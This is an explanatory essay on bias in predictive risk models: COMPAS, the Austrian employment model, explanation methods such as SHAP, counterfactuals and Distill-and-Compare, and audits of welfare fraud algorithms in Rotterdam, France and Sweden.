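The formula takes the base rate, p, as given, and in the Florida data p was a rate of arrest. Chouldechova considered this a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest after two years may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing.

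Suppose 60 per cent of defendants in both groups reoffend, but police arrest five-sixths of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example above, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool calibrated to arrests will hide the difference in arrest rates. Among defendants with a score of 0.4, 40 per cent of each group will be arrested again, but 48 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B will reoffend. The company could still truthfully report that a given score means the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

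The false positive rates have the same weakness. Some of the people ProPublica counted as wrongly flagged had probably reoffended without being arrested, and nobody knows how many in each group.

The Oakland drug arrests and the smartphone data on police patrols are good evidence that arrests record some offences very unequally. Victims' reporting can add to this inequality. If victims report assaults between two Black people more often than other assaults, as in the American figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite, more Black offenders will come to police attention even if officers treat everyone alike.

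For robbery and assault, arrests may understate the difference in offending between Black and white people. In *Race and the Probability of Arrest* (2003), Stewart D'Alessio and Lisa Stolzenberg examined US police records of violent incidents and found that white offenders had somewhat higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for these two crimes. Their data include only incidents that police knew about, so they don't show how much unreported violence each group commits.

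ProPublica also mentions a study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp of about 34,000 federal offenders, which concluded that Black offenders' higher average scores on another tool were not due to bias. The study is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because a test against recorded reoffending would miss a bias in the records.

The reliability of a base rate therefore depends on the offence. Arrests are probably a reasonable guide to robbery but a poor guide to drug possession. The general COMPAS score mixed serious and minor offences, and ProPublica's definition of reoffending included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, where officers have a lot of discretion over whether to make an arrest. Some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent may come from such arrests, but the Florida data can't show how much. Restricting the analysis to violent crime doesn't settle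 the dispute, because ProPublica found that Black defendants were also about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated a higher risk for violence.

Lopez's first question, whether the data match reality, is much harder to answer for COMPAS than for the Austrian model because no complete record exists for most types of crime.

### When a forecast brings help

Some of the disagreement might disappear if a high score brought help. Lopez argues that the Austrian forecasts could have been an "emancipatory" tool if the service had used them to find the people the labour market treats worst and supported them first. The model would have stayed the same, including its deduction for women. Fahimi and colleagues go further and suggest that explanations of a model can help diagnose an unequal society.

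Chouldechova's analysis of penalties shows how much the use matters. Suppose a court adds m months to the sentence of everyone a tool flags. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference between two groups is

m × (FPR in the first group − FPR in the second).

If a flag added 12 months to a sentence, then at ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who were not. If the flag instead brought 12 months of housing support, the same Black defendants would get about 2.6 months more support on average than their white counterparts. Some public money would go to people who might have managed without it, which is a much smaller wrong than locking them up.

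But a programme that offers help makes its own unfair errors, because the people it misses go without that help. If COMPAS had decided who got housing support, it would have left out 48 per cent of the white defendants who went on to be rearrested and 28 per cent of the Black ones. The women whom the Austrian model wrongly placed in the high group were in the same position. Switching from punishment to help changes which error rate matters most, and sometimes which group has the stronger complaint.

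A forecast of disadvantage also doesn't show who would benefit from help. The Austrian model estimated a person's chance of finding work, not how much a training course would raise it. The service's plan made sense if courses helped the middle group most. Lopez's proposal makes sense if they help the low group, or if fairness requires supporting that group even at a higher cost per job. To find out whom the courses helped, the service would have had to compare similar people who did and didn't take them. Kern and colleagues found that different rules for allocating help based on the German predictions could have very different implications for fairness.

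Institutions can also describe an intrusion as help. A child protection agency may see an investigation as a first step towards supporting a family, while the parents experience it as an accusation. Likewise, the Austrian service's outside agencies were supposed to help the low group. A reasonable test of whether an offer is help is whether the person can refuse it without losing anything. An optional training course passes, but a home visit that the family can't turn down doesn't.

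There is also a case for using accurate forecasts to decide whom to detain or investigate. A dangerous defendant who is released may harm someone, and victims often come from the same disadvantaged neighbourhoods as the people a tool flags. A court that ignored real differences in risk would leave potential victims less safe. This argument is strongest for serious violence, where the harm is large and arrests are a better measure of offending. It is much weaker for a welfare office looking for small overpayments, because honest claimants would face investigation for belonging to a group with a higher recorded fraud rate, which the office's own past checks may have produced.

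## How do explanation methods show what a model has learned?

An office can't tell whether its model has picked up an investigator's habit or a real difference between people until it finds out what the model has learned. The commission that investigated St George's could read Franglen's rules. But many modern models consist of thousands of numbers that mean little to a reader, so researchers have developed ways to explain them.

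*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the mid-1990s, in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the features through layers of weighted sums and are very hard to read. But the researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced plain if-then rules, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

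The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble early and get to a doctor sooner. A hospital that used the model to send asthmatics home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The problem came from the hospitals' response, which had changed the outcome, and not from the label, since deaths are hard to misrecord. Extra help similarly made one group of job seekers look low-risk in the employment office example.

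The project could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but nobody could tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, where a doctor could find the weight on asthma and change it. Logistic regression was less accurate. In one of the project's datasets, the neural network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

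### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for its whole working to be read directly. One family of such models has the additive form

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of the outcome, b is a starting value, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points feature j adds or subtracts. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Each fⱼ is a straight line in logistic regression but can be a curve in a generalised additive model, so age, for example, can make no difference until 50 and then have a growing effect.

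Suppose the welfare office's model starts with a score of −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. A failed language test adds 1.0 and four missed appointments add 0.4, which brings the score to −0.8, or 31 per cent. Without the language points, the score would be −1.8, or 14 per cent. Anyone with the table of points can do this calculation for any claimant.

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released a modern version, the explainable boosting machine, as free software. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm takes one feature and fits a few yes-or-no splits, such as "more than three missed appointments?", to the errors the model still makes. It adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features doesn't matter.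 The algorithm can also add terms for pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid.

A readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one, though people often assume otherwise. Nori and colleagues compared the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, with other methods on five datasets. It was the best or joint best on four and close behind on the fifth. The other methods included random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees. Every method ran on its default settings, so careful tuning might change the order. But an office that chooses an unreadable model for the kind of tables public bodies keep should at least have tested a readable one.

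Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model with pairwise interactions. It was slightly more accurate than random forests and logistic regression. Its curves again showed a lower risk for asthmatics, and also for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The rule-based system had not revealed these last two patterns in the 1990s, though the neural network had probably learned them.

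The curves also exposed recording habits. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as 0. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the second could reflect doctors treating the very old differently or be an accident of the data. Caruana (2022) later warned that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human, social or policy effects. A sudden step in a welfare model's curve would be a good reason to ask which office rule applies at that point.

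A reader still has to know what the model is for. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is correct for an insurer forecasting deaths under current care but dangerous for a hospital deciding whom to admit. The curves show correlations, and they can change when somebody adds or removes a feature. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions was readable in principle, but it had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read, so they explained it by listing the largest contributions for individual patients.

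### Dividing a score with Shapley values

Many offices already have a model without readable curves. Feature attribution can explain it one person at a time, by dividing a score among the features that produced it. This is harder than it sounds when features work together. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Passed language test | Failed language test |
|---|---|---|
| Older claimant | 0.2 | 0.5 |
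| Young claimant | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A young claimant who failed the language test scores 0.8, while an older one who passed scores 0.2. If we start with the older claimant and change the test result first, the score rises by 0.3 to 0.5, and changing the age then adds another 0.3. If we change the age first, it adds only 0.1, and the test result then adds 0.5. The Shapley value, from a 1953 method for sharing a game's winnings among its players, is each feature's average contribution over all orders. The test result gets (0.3 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.4 and age gets (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 difference between the two claimants' scores.

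With M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of other features. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this formula. The paper showed that, once v is fixed, the formula gives the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing feature's share must be zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Twenty features can form over a million sets, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

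Most models can't produce a score when features are missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a reference group and averages the resulting scores. The choice of group can greatly change the explanation. Suppose a model is a simple weighted sum in which failing the language test adds 0.3 to the score. For a claimant who failed, SHAP attributes 0.3 × (1 − the proportion of the reference group who failed) to the test. That is 0.27 if the reference group is all claimants, of whom 10 per cent failed, but only 0.06 if it is the people the office investigated in the past, of whom 80 per cent failed. An office that used its old case files as the reference could make the test appear to have little effect, because it had investigated so many people who failed.

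We also have to choose whether the filled-in values should respect the links between features. In the East and West example, the office had deleted the group column, and everyone in East scored 18 per cent and everyone in West 12. A member of group B who lives in East is therefore 3 points above the average of 15. "Interventional" Shapley values ignore the links, so all 3 points go to district and none to group, which the model never uses. "Observational" values respect the links and measure how much knowing each fact changes the expected score. Knowing only that someone belongs to group B raises the expected score from 15 to 16.8, but it adds nothing once we know the district. Group gets the average of these two effects, (1.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.9 points, and district gets the remaining 2.1.

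Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and observational values are useful for different purposes. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, and replaced each applicant's most important features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used interventional values to choose the features, so these are better for telling an applicant what to change. Observational values can reveal that a model still depends on a characteristic that has been removed from it. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not use it, because it was linked to other measurements. An auditor needs data on the characteristic to do this, and could also use ordinary correlations to look for proxies.

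*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) therefore shows that a feature has no single Shapley value until somebody has made these choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend reporting those choices alongside every result.

### Changing the person and scoring again

A counterfactual explanation shows which change to a person's features would change the result. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. To find such a change, a computer looks for an altered person x′ who minimises

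λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part measures how far the new score f(x′) is from the desired score y′. The second measures how far x′ is from the real person x. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features. With a cruder measure, their search produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6.

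Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. For the three white students, only the exam score had to change. For the two Black students, the score had to be higher and their race had to be white. This is direct evidence that the network used race against those two students. Race didn't appear in the white students' explanations, although the same network had scored them, so the absence of a protected characteristic from an explanation doesn't show that it made no difference. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics were a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

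A related test does work on a large scale. An auditor changes one feature to the same value for everyone, leaves the rest alone, scores everyone again and counts the decisions that change, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. Suppose the model in the table above flags scores of 0.5 or more, so that it flags everyone who failed the language test. If the auditor changes every test result to a pass, the model flags nobody. If the auditor makes everyone older, no decision changes, because those who failed still score 0.5. Yet youth had a Shapley share of 0.2 in the young claimant's score. The two results are consistent because the Shapley share measures how much youth added to the score, while this test counts only the decisions that change.

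*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the test to software that screens job applicants. The audit changes an applicant's protected characteristics and their close proxies together, while holding features such as skills and experience fixed. If a rejected applicant would then have advanced, the audit counts that applicant as harmed. The auditor has to decide which features are proxies and which measure merit, and reasonable people could disagree about how to classify language skill.

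Changing only the sex or race column reveals nothing if the model doesn't use that column. *FlipTest* (2019) instead matches members of one group with similar members of the other and compares their results, so that correlated features change too. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) starts with people the model rejected and finds changes that would get them accepted. A second model predicts each person's gender before and after the changes. If it often classifies rejected women as men after the changes, the first model is probably relying on proxies for gender.

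### Comparing a score with what happened

These tests require running the model on new inputs, which vendors often refuse to allow. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs only a file of people's features, their scores and what later happened to them. An auditor trains two additive models on the file, a "mimic" model that predicts the score and an "outcome" model that predicts the real outcome. Both models are sums of curves over the same features, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher for some group, the score assigns that group more risk than the recorded outcomes justify.

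Tan and colleagues first tested the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. A published formula for finding weapons in New York police stops gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 each for signs of criminal activity and a bulge in clothing. The mimic recovered those weights and gave every other feature zero. Chicago's police released 16 features for a score that predicted involvement in shootings, and said the score used only eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. This supports the police's account of the inputs.

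For COMPAS, they used ProPublica's data. The two models agreed closely about the number of previous offences, but they differed in other ways:

- The score treated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the rearrest records suggested.
- It overstated women's risk and understated men's.
- It rated defendants aged 18 and 19 as low-risk, although their rearrest risk appeared to be the highest of any age.

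The racial difference is compatible with the earlier finding that the scores were roughly calibrated for both races. Tan and colleagues' curves hold features such as age and previous offences fixed, and errors for those features can offset the error for race in the overall averages.

But the COMPAS results are weaker than those for Chicago, because the mimic copied the score poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and random forests did no better. Tan and colleagues also tested whether ProPublica's data lacked important features. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The COMPAS models did so, with a small but clear correlation of 0.10 to 0.13. Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore come from information that the company had and ProPublica didn't.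 And because the outcome was rearrest, the comparison would not reveal a bias in policing.

The method can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. In LendingClub's data, having a mortgage raised the risk of default sharply in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, but the company's score changed much less. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its model slowly.

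### Tracing the bias to the files

An explanation based on features might show that a model relies on age, but not which of the office's records taught it to. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system called Gopher that looks for the records responsible. Let F be a measure of bias, such as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The responsibility of a set of training records S is

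R(S) = (F with all records − F after removing S and retraining) ÷ F with all records.

If the gap is 20 points and falls to 12 when the office leaves out a certain set of files, that set has a responsibility of 0.4.

Retraining the model for every possible set would take far too long, so Gopher works in stages.

1. It lists simple descriptions of records, such as "aged 45 or over", and drops any that cover less than a chosen share of the data, for example 5 per cent.
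2. It estimates how removing each set would change the bias.
3. It combines descriptions, as in "aged 45 or over and female", and keeps a combination only if it has more responsibility than either part.
4. It ranks the sets by responsibility divided by their share of the data, and skips any that largely repeat a higher one.

The estimate in the second stage uses influence functions. Training stops at the weights where the average error is lowest. Removing one of n records shifts that lowest point by approximately

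(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L,

where ∇L is the change in the weights that would raise the model's error on that record fastest, and H measures how steeply the average error rises around the lowest point. Training had pulled the weights the other way to fit the record, so removing it lets them move back. Gopher adds a correction for records that resemble each other, because their effects don't simply add up.

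On a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, Gopher took 18 seconds to explain why a credit model favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5 per cent of the records, and removing them cut the bias by 55 per cent. Another model used data on 72,548 stops by New York police to predict whether officers would frisk the person. The sets of records Gopher found in this data consisted of Black people whom officers had frisked and white people whom they had not. The top set covered 17 per cent of the records and accounted for about a quarter of the racial bias.

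Gopher can also look for ways to change the records instead of deleting them. One of its sets contained records of white people whom officers did not frisk, although the officers reported that these people seemed to be studying a potential victim. Changing details of those records reduced the bias more than removing them did.

Pradhan and colleagues also used a US census dataset that records married people's income as their household's income. The data contain more married men than married women, so this makes men look better paid. Gopher's results on this dataset were modest, partly because influence functions give poor estimates for neural networks. The best set reduced the gender bias by 12 per cent.

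An office can use responsibility to decide which files to reread first, which is useful when there are 10,000 of them and an independent assessor has time for 200. High responsibility doesn't prove that the records are wrong, since the older bank customers may really have repaid their loans.

### What each method needs

An office with its own model and training data can use all of these methods. An outsider's choice depends on what the office or a court makes available, and a claimant with only a decision letter can't use any of them without the office's help.

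| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable additive model | How does each feature change everyone's score? | The model's curves |
| Shapley values | How much did each feature add to this person's score, compared with a reference group? | The ability to run the model, and data on the reference group |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change would give this person a different result? | The ability to run the model |
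| Changing a feature for everyone | How many decisions depend on this feature? | The ability to run the model, and many people's records |
| Distill-and-Compare | Where does the score differ from recorded outcomes? | A file of features, scores and outcomes |
| Data-based explanation | Which training records produce the gap between groups? | The training data, the model's weights and the way it was trained |

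## What have outsiders found when they opened welfare risk models?

Outsiders rarely get the access that most explanation methods need, but a group of journalists got nearly all of it in Rotterdam. The city pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began ranking them with a model from the consulting firm Accenture that estimated how likely each person was to be breaking the benefit rules. Officials treated the top 10 per cent as high-risk and usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year from the top of the list. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home. According to Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that led the journalists' inquiry, they reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits. People could lose part of their benefit or face a large repayment demand because of a small error.

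Lighthouse Reports used freedom of information requests to ask governments across Europe for the code, training data and evaluations of models like this one. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it enough to work with. Rotterdam first released the model's training code, a list of its 315 variables and the city's own performance tests. After months of negotiation, it also released the model file for 2020 and 2021, so the reporters could score anyone they liked.

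Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent the reporters charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the real rows of data in the code behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Their investigation, one of the most thorough outside tests of a welfare model, depended partly on this accidental disclosure. The city said the disclosure should not have happened and asked them to delete the file. The reporters consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep it until they had published.

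### What the Rotterdam model learned from

The model was a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no questions to a person, such as "Is this person a woman?", and assigns a number based on the answers. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model combines all 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Each answer determines the next question, so the same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's. This makes the model much harder to read than a table of points.

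WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), produced with Lighthouse Reports, counted 54 variables that recorded a caseworker's opinion, such as how well somebody could influence others. For written comments, the model used only whether the field was filled in, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed a fraud model. Another variable stored the person's language as a number. About half of the people had a 0, which the model used even though the city did not know what it meant.

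The training data came from 12,707 past investigations. The label was "yes" for any breach of the rules, whether deliberate or not. Rotterdam says many breaches happen because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or living situation, through a process that many of them don't understand. People who read Dutch badly could therefore be labelled "yes" more often without being any less honest.

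About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21 per cent of recipients whom the city had picked at random. The difference arose because the city had also investigated people after anonymous tips and in themed checks, such as one on all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. This is the selective labels problem, and it would have distorted the ranking more if the tips and themed checks fell mostly on certain groups. The city would not say how it had chosen the people in the data.

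The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important variable, with almost three times the influence of the next one, and younger people got higher scores. Even if the city had picked those 52 people at random, a true violation rate of 21 per cent could easily have looked like 10 or 32 per cent. WIRED concluded that the sample was too small to show anything about young people. That is fair for people in their early twenties, but the model also gave 30-year-olds higher scores than 60-year-olds. For that comparison it had over 12,600 files to learn from, so the problem was not simply a lack of data.

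### Two tests for bias

The reporters tested all 315 variables in two ways. First, they tested for statistical parity between real groups in the training data, such as men and women. They counted a person as flagged if the score was in the top 10 per cent, the definition in the city's own code.

In the second test, the reporters changed one trait for everyone and scored them again. In one copy of the data all 12,707 people were men, and in another they were all women. Some variables had to change together, and the reporters found more than 130 rules for this, such as that anyone with two children must also be a parent. They also ran both tests on artificial people generated to resemble the real ones, in case the model behaved unusually on data it had already learned from. The results were mostly similar.

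The two tests sometimes gave quite different answers.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing the trait for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost 2 times as often as people who have passed | Flagged over 1.5 times as often as people who passed 720 days ago |
| Is a parent | Flagged 1.7 times as often as the average person | Flagged 1.09 times as often (with one child) |
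| Is a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Parents were in the high-risk group far more often than other people, but having a child accounted for only a little of this. The rest came from things that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. Being a woman raised a person's score, but other differences between the sexes hid part of this effect. Among the artificial people, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although changing someone from a man to a woman raised the score. An auditor who had only compared how often the model flagged each sex among them would have missed the bias against women.

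In the second test, the model flagged women 1.13 times as often as average and men 0.90 times as often, so it was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. Language had a larger effect. When the reporters set all of the roughly 20 variables describing a person's Dutch skills to "poor" for everyone, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set them all to "good".

The effect of language would have been hard to guess from the city's list of important variables. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of that list. The number of days since somebody received a language requirement ranks 11th, having met the requirement ranks 44th, and spoken Dutch ranks 49th. Each looks minor because the model spread the effect of language over many columns.

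Poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin, since an American who moves to Rotterdam may not speak Dutch either, but few such people are on welfare. Nationally, 51 per cent of people who receive municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background, and 9 per cent have a Western one. Rotterdam refused to give its own figures.

### Profiles of a struggling mother and a migrant worker

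The reporters also changed several traits at once, to reflect how traits combine in real people. They created two characters based on interviews with people the city had investigated: "Sara", a single mother with money problems, and "Yusef", an Arabic speaker who shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who would rank 16,815 out of 30,000, where a higher number means higher risk. Anyone ranked above 27,000 was likely to face an investigation.

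| Change | Places moved towards an investigation |
|---|---|
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 |
| Has two children | 2,134 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 |

Together these changes put Sara at about 28,700, well inside the high-risk group. The rankings are approximate because the reporters simulated the list from only the average and spread of the city's real scores, which were all they had.

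When the reporters then gave everyone in the data the combined traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26 per cent of them, over five times the share it flagged when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. The reporters built these profiles from traits they already knew would raise the score, so five times is close to the largest gap they could find and is a poor guide to the average gap between migrants and other recipients. Changing everyone's traits also creates some unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The 2.22 figure for language is better evidence of how the model treated a large group, because it reflects a change in only one kind of information about each person.

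### What the reporters could not test

The training data that Rotterdam released by accident did not include the labels, so the reporters knew whom the model flagged but not who had broken the rules. They therefore could not calculate false positive rates or check whether the scores were calibrated. The city refused to provide outcomes for each group, citing privacy. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that if people with poor Dutch did break the rules more often, even by accident, a model that worked as intended would also flag more of them.

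The labels alone would not have been enough either, because the reporters also did not know which people the city had picked at random.

They did get the city's own assessment of overall accuracy, which rated the model 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the model's accuracy curve and called it "essentially random guessing". This seems slightly harsh, because if random checks find a breach in 21 of 100 cases, a method 50 per cent better finds about 32, which is a real gain for an office with few investigators. But the other 68 people would be investigated despite having done nothing wrong, and the model would have chosen them partly because of their sex, their age or how well they spoke Dutch.

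### How Rotterdam responded

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, more than a year before the reporters published these results. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city acted after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had also investigated and published *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), and the city accepted all of its recommendations. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)* describes a second report from the office as considerably milder.

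The city had been less open about the problem at first. Its code contained a script to test whether the model flagged people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status too often. Staff never ran it, but they ran similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented. Yet in 2021 Richard Moti, the city politician responsible for welfare, said there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the algorithm.

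In a letter that August, which van Schie and colleagues analyse, Moti listed the variables the city was removing. They included sex and several language variables, but the city kept the number of children and the "age at first childbirth", which it calculated by subtracting the age of a woman's oldest child from her own. A model can still identify many mothers from that variable. The city later concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. It said it was designing a new model that would be easy to explain and avoid any appearance of bias, but it declined to give details. Amsterdam made a similar attempt with a model called Smart Check.

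Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have found these biases before it used the model, by reading the list of variables with the history of Dutch welfare policy in mind. Officials had long treated single migrant mothers as suspect, and many of the variables concern children, partners and language. Reading the list takes little effort and would have raised the right concerns, but it doesn't show how much each variable matters. A reader would probably have worried about parenthood at least as much as language, but the second test showed that having a child had a small effect of its own, while poor Dutch more than doubled a person's chance of being in the high-risk group.

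### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch public already had reason to distrust such models. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and people with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those accused. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The Dutch tax authorities had a machine learning model that selected parents for investigation, and the country's data protection authority criticised the model for using information on whether a person was a Dutch national. But the model was only one of the ways officials chose whom to investigate, and Lighthouse Reports says the extent of its role remains unclear. Even so, people often describe the scandal as the work of an algorithm. O'Sullivan (2026), for example, writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the system's design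 penalised dual nationality and low income.

Van Schie and colleagues connect the scandal with FSV, a separate register of suspected fraud that held notes on people's "non-western appearance" and their donations to mosques. An authority that kept such notes could discriminate without any model. So the scandal is good evidence that the tax authorities discriminated, but weak evidence of how much harm a predictive model did.

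### France

Outsiders can still learn a lot with less access, depending on what an agency releases. The local offices of France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, pay benefits to 13.8 million households and use a model to help decide which ones to check for overpayments. On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the complete model it had just put into use, with its source code. It had previously refused to disclose the code of the model then in use.

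CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a model that avoids several of Rotterdam's mistakes. CNAF trained it on 12,000 files picked at random and checked, so tips and themed checks could not distort the data. The model predicts overpayments of at least €600 that lasted six months or more, which CNAF found in 18 per cent of those files. It is a logistic regression, so anyone can read the weight on each variable. CNAF left out sex, address, nationality and records of how people contact the office. It will keep the model fixed for several years so that the results of its checks don't feed back into the scores.

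Anyone can now see that the score goes up if a household receives the minimum income benefit or has a partner out of work, and down if its income is more than 1.5 times the minimum wage. But the code doesn't show which households score highest, because that also depends on how these traits are distributed among 13.8 million households.

In an internal study, CNAF's own statisticians compared the 5 per cent of recipients with the highest scores in 2024 with all recipients, for both the old model and the new one. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the study and used it in a lawsuit. According to the group's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), households on the minimum income, housing support and a benefit for lone parents were over-represented among the highest scorers under both models. So were families who receive an allowance for a disabled child, although the new model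 has no variable for disability benefits. As in Allegheny County, scores differed by a characteristic that the model left out.

CNAF replied in court that the study was neither reliable nor significant. It also argued that its method tends "by construction" to select poorer households more than better-off ones, and that it needs the disputed variables anyway to calculate what people are owed. The plaintiffs answered that using a fact to calculate a benefit is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. They also defended the choice of the top 5 per cent. The model led to 254,158 checks in 2021, about 1.9 per cent of households, so nearly everyone it selected would be in that group.

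CNAF has a point, because a household whose benefits depend on its monthly income has more chances to be overpaid than one that gets a fixed sum. Over-representation alone doesn't show that the model makes more mistakes about poor households. But CNAF knows who had been overpaid in its 12,000 random files, so it could calculate how often the model flags people in each group who had made no serious error. We would learn more from those rates than from either the code or the study.

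When La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) appeared in January, 25 organisations had joined the case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and they expected a hearing that spring. The French ombudsperson had already told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory. CNAF continues to defend the new model, presenting it in a 2026 press pack as a more transparent way to target checks. The debate inside CNAF is more open. According to minutes of a working group of its ethics committee, published by CNAF (2025), a discussion of random checks will be hard to avoid.

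### Sweden and the United Kingdom

In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners examined how Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, chose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for looking after a sick child. The agency would not explain how its model worked. But the reporters obtained data from a government inspectorate on people the agency had investigated in 2017, including some it had chosen at random, and on what the investigations found. This let them calculate error rates, which the Rotterdam team could not do. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and that it also wrongly flagged members of these groups more often. Without access to the model, they could not say which variables were responsible for these disparities. The agency replied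 that its system was lawful and that a member of staff always made the decision.

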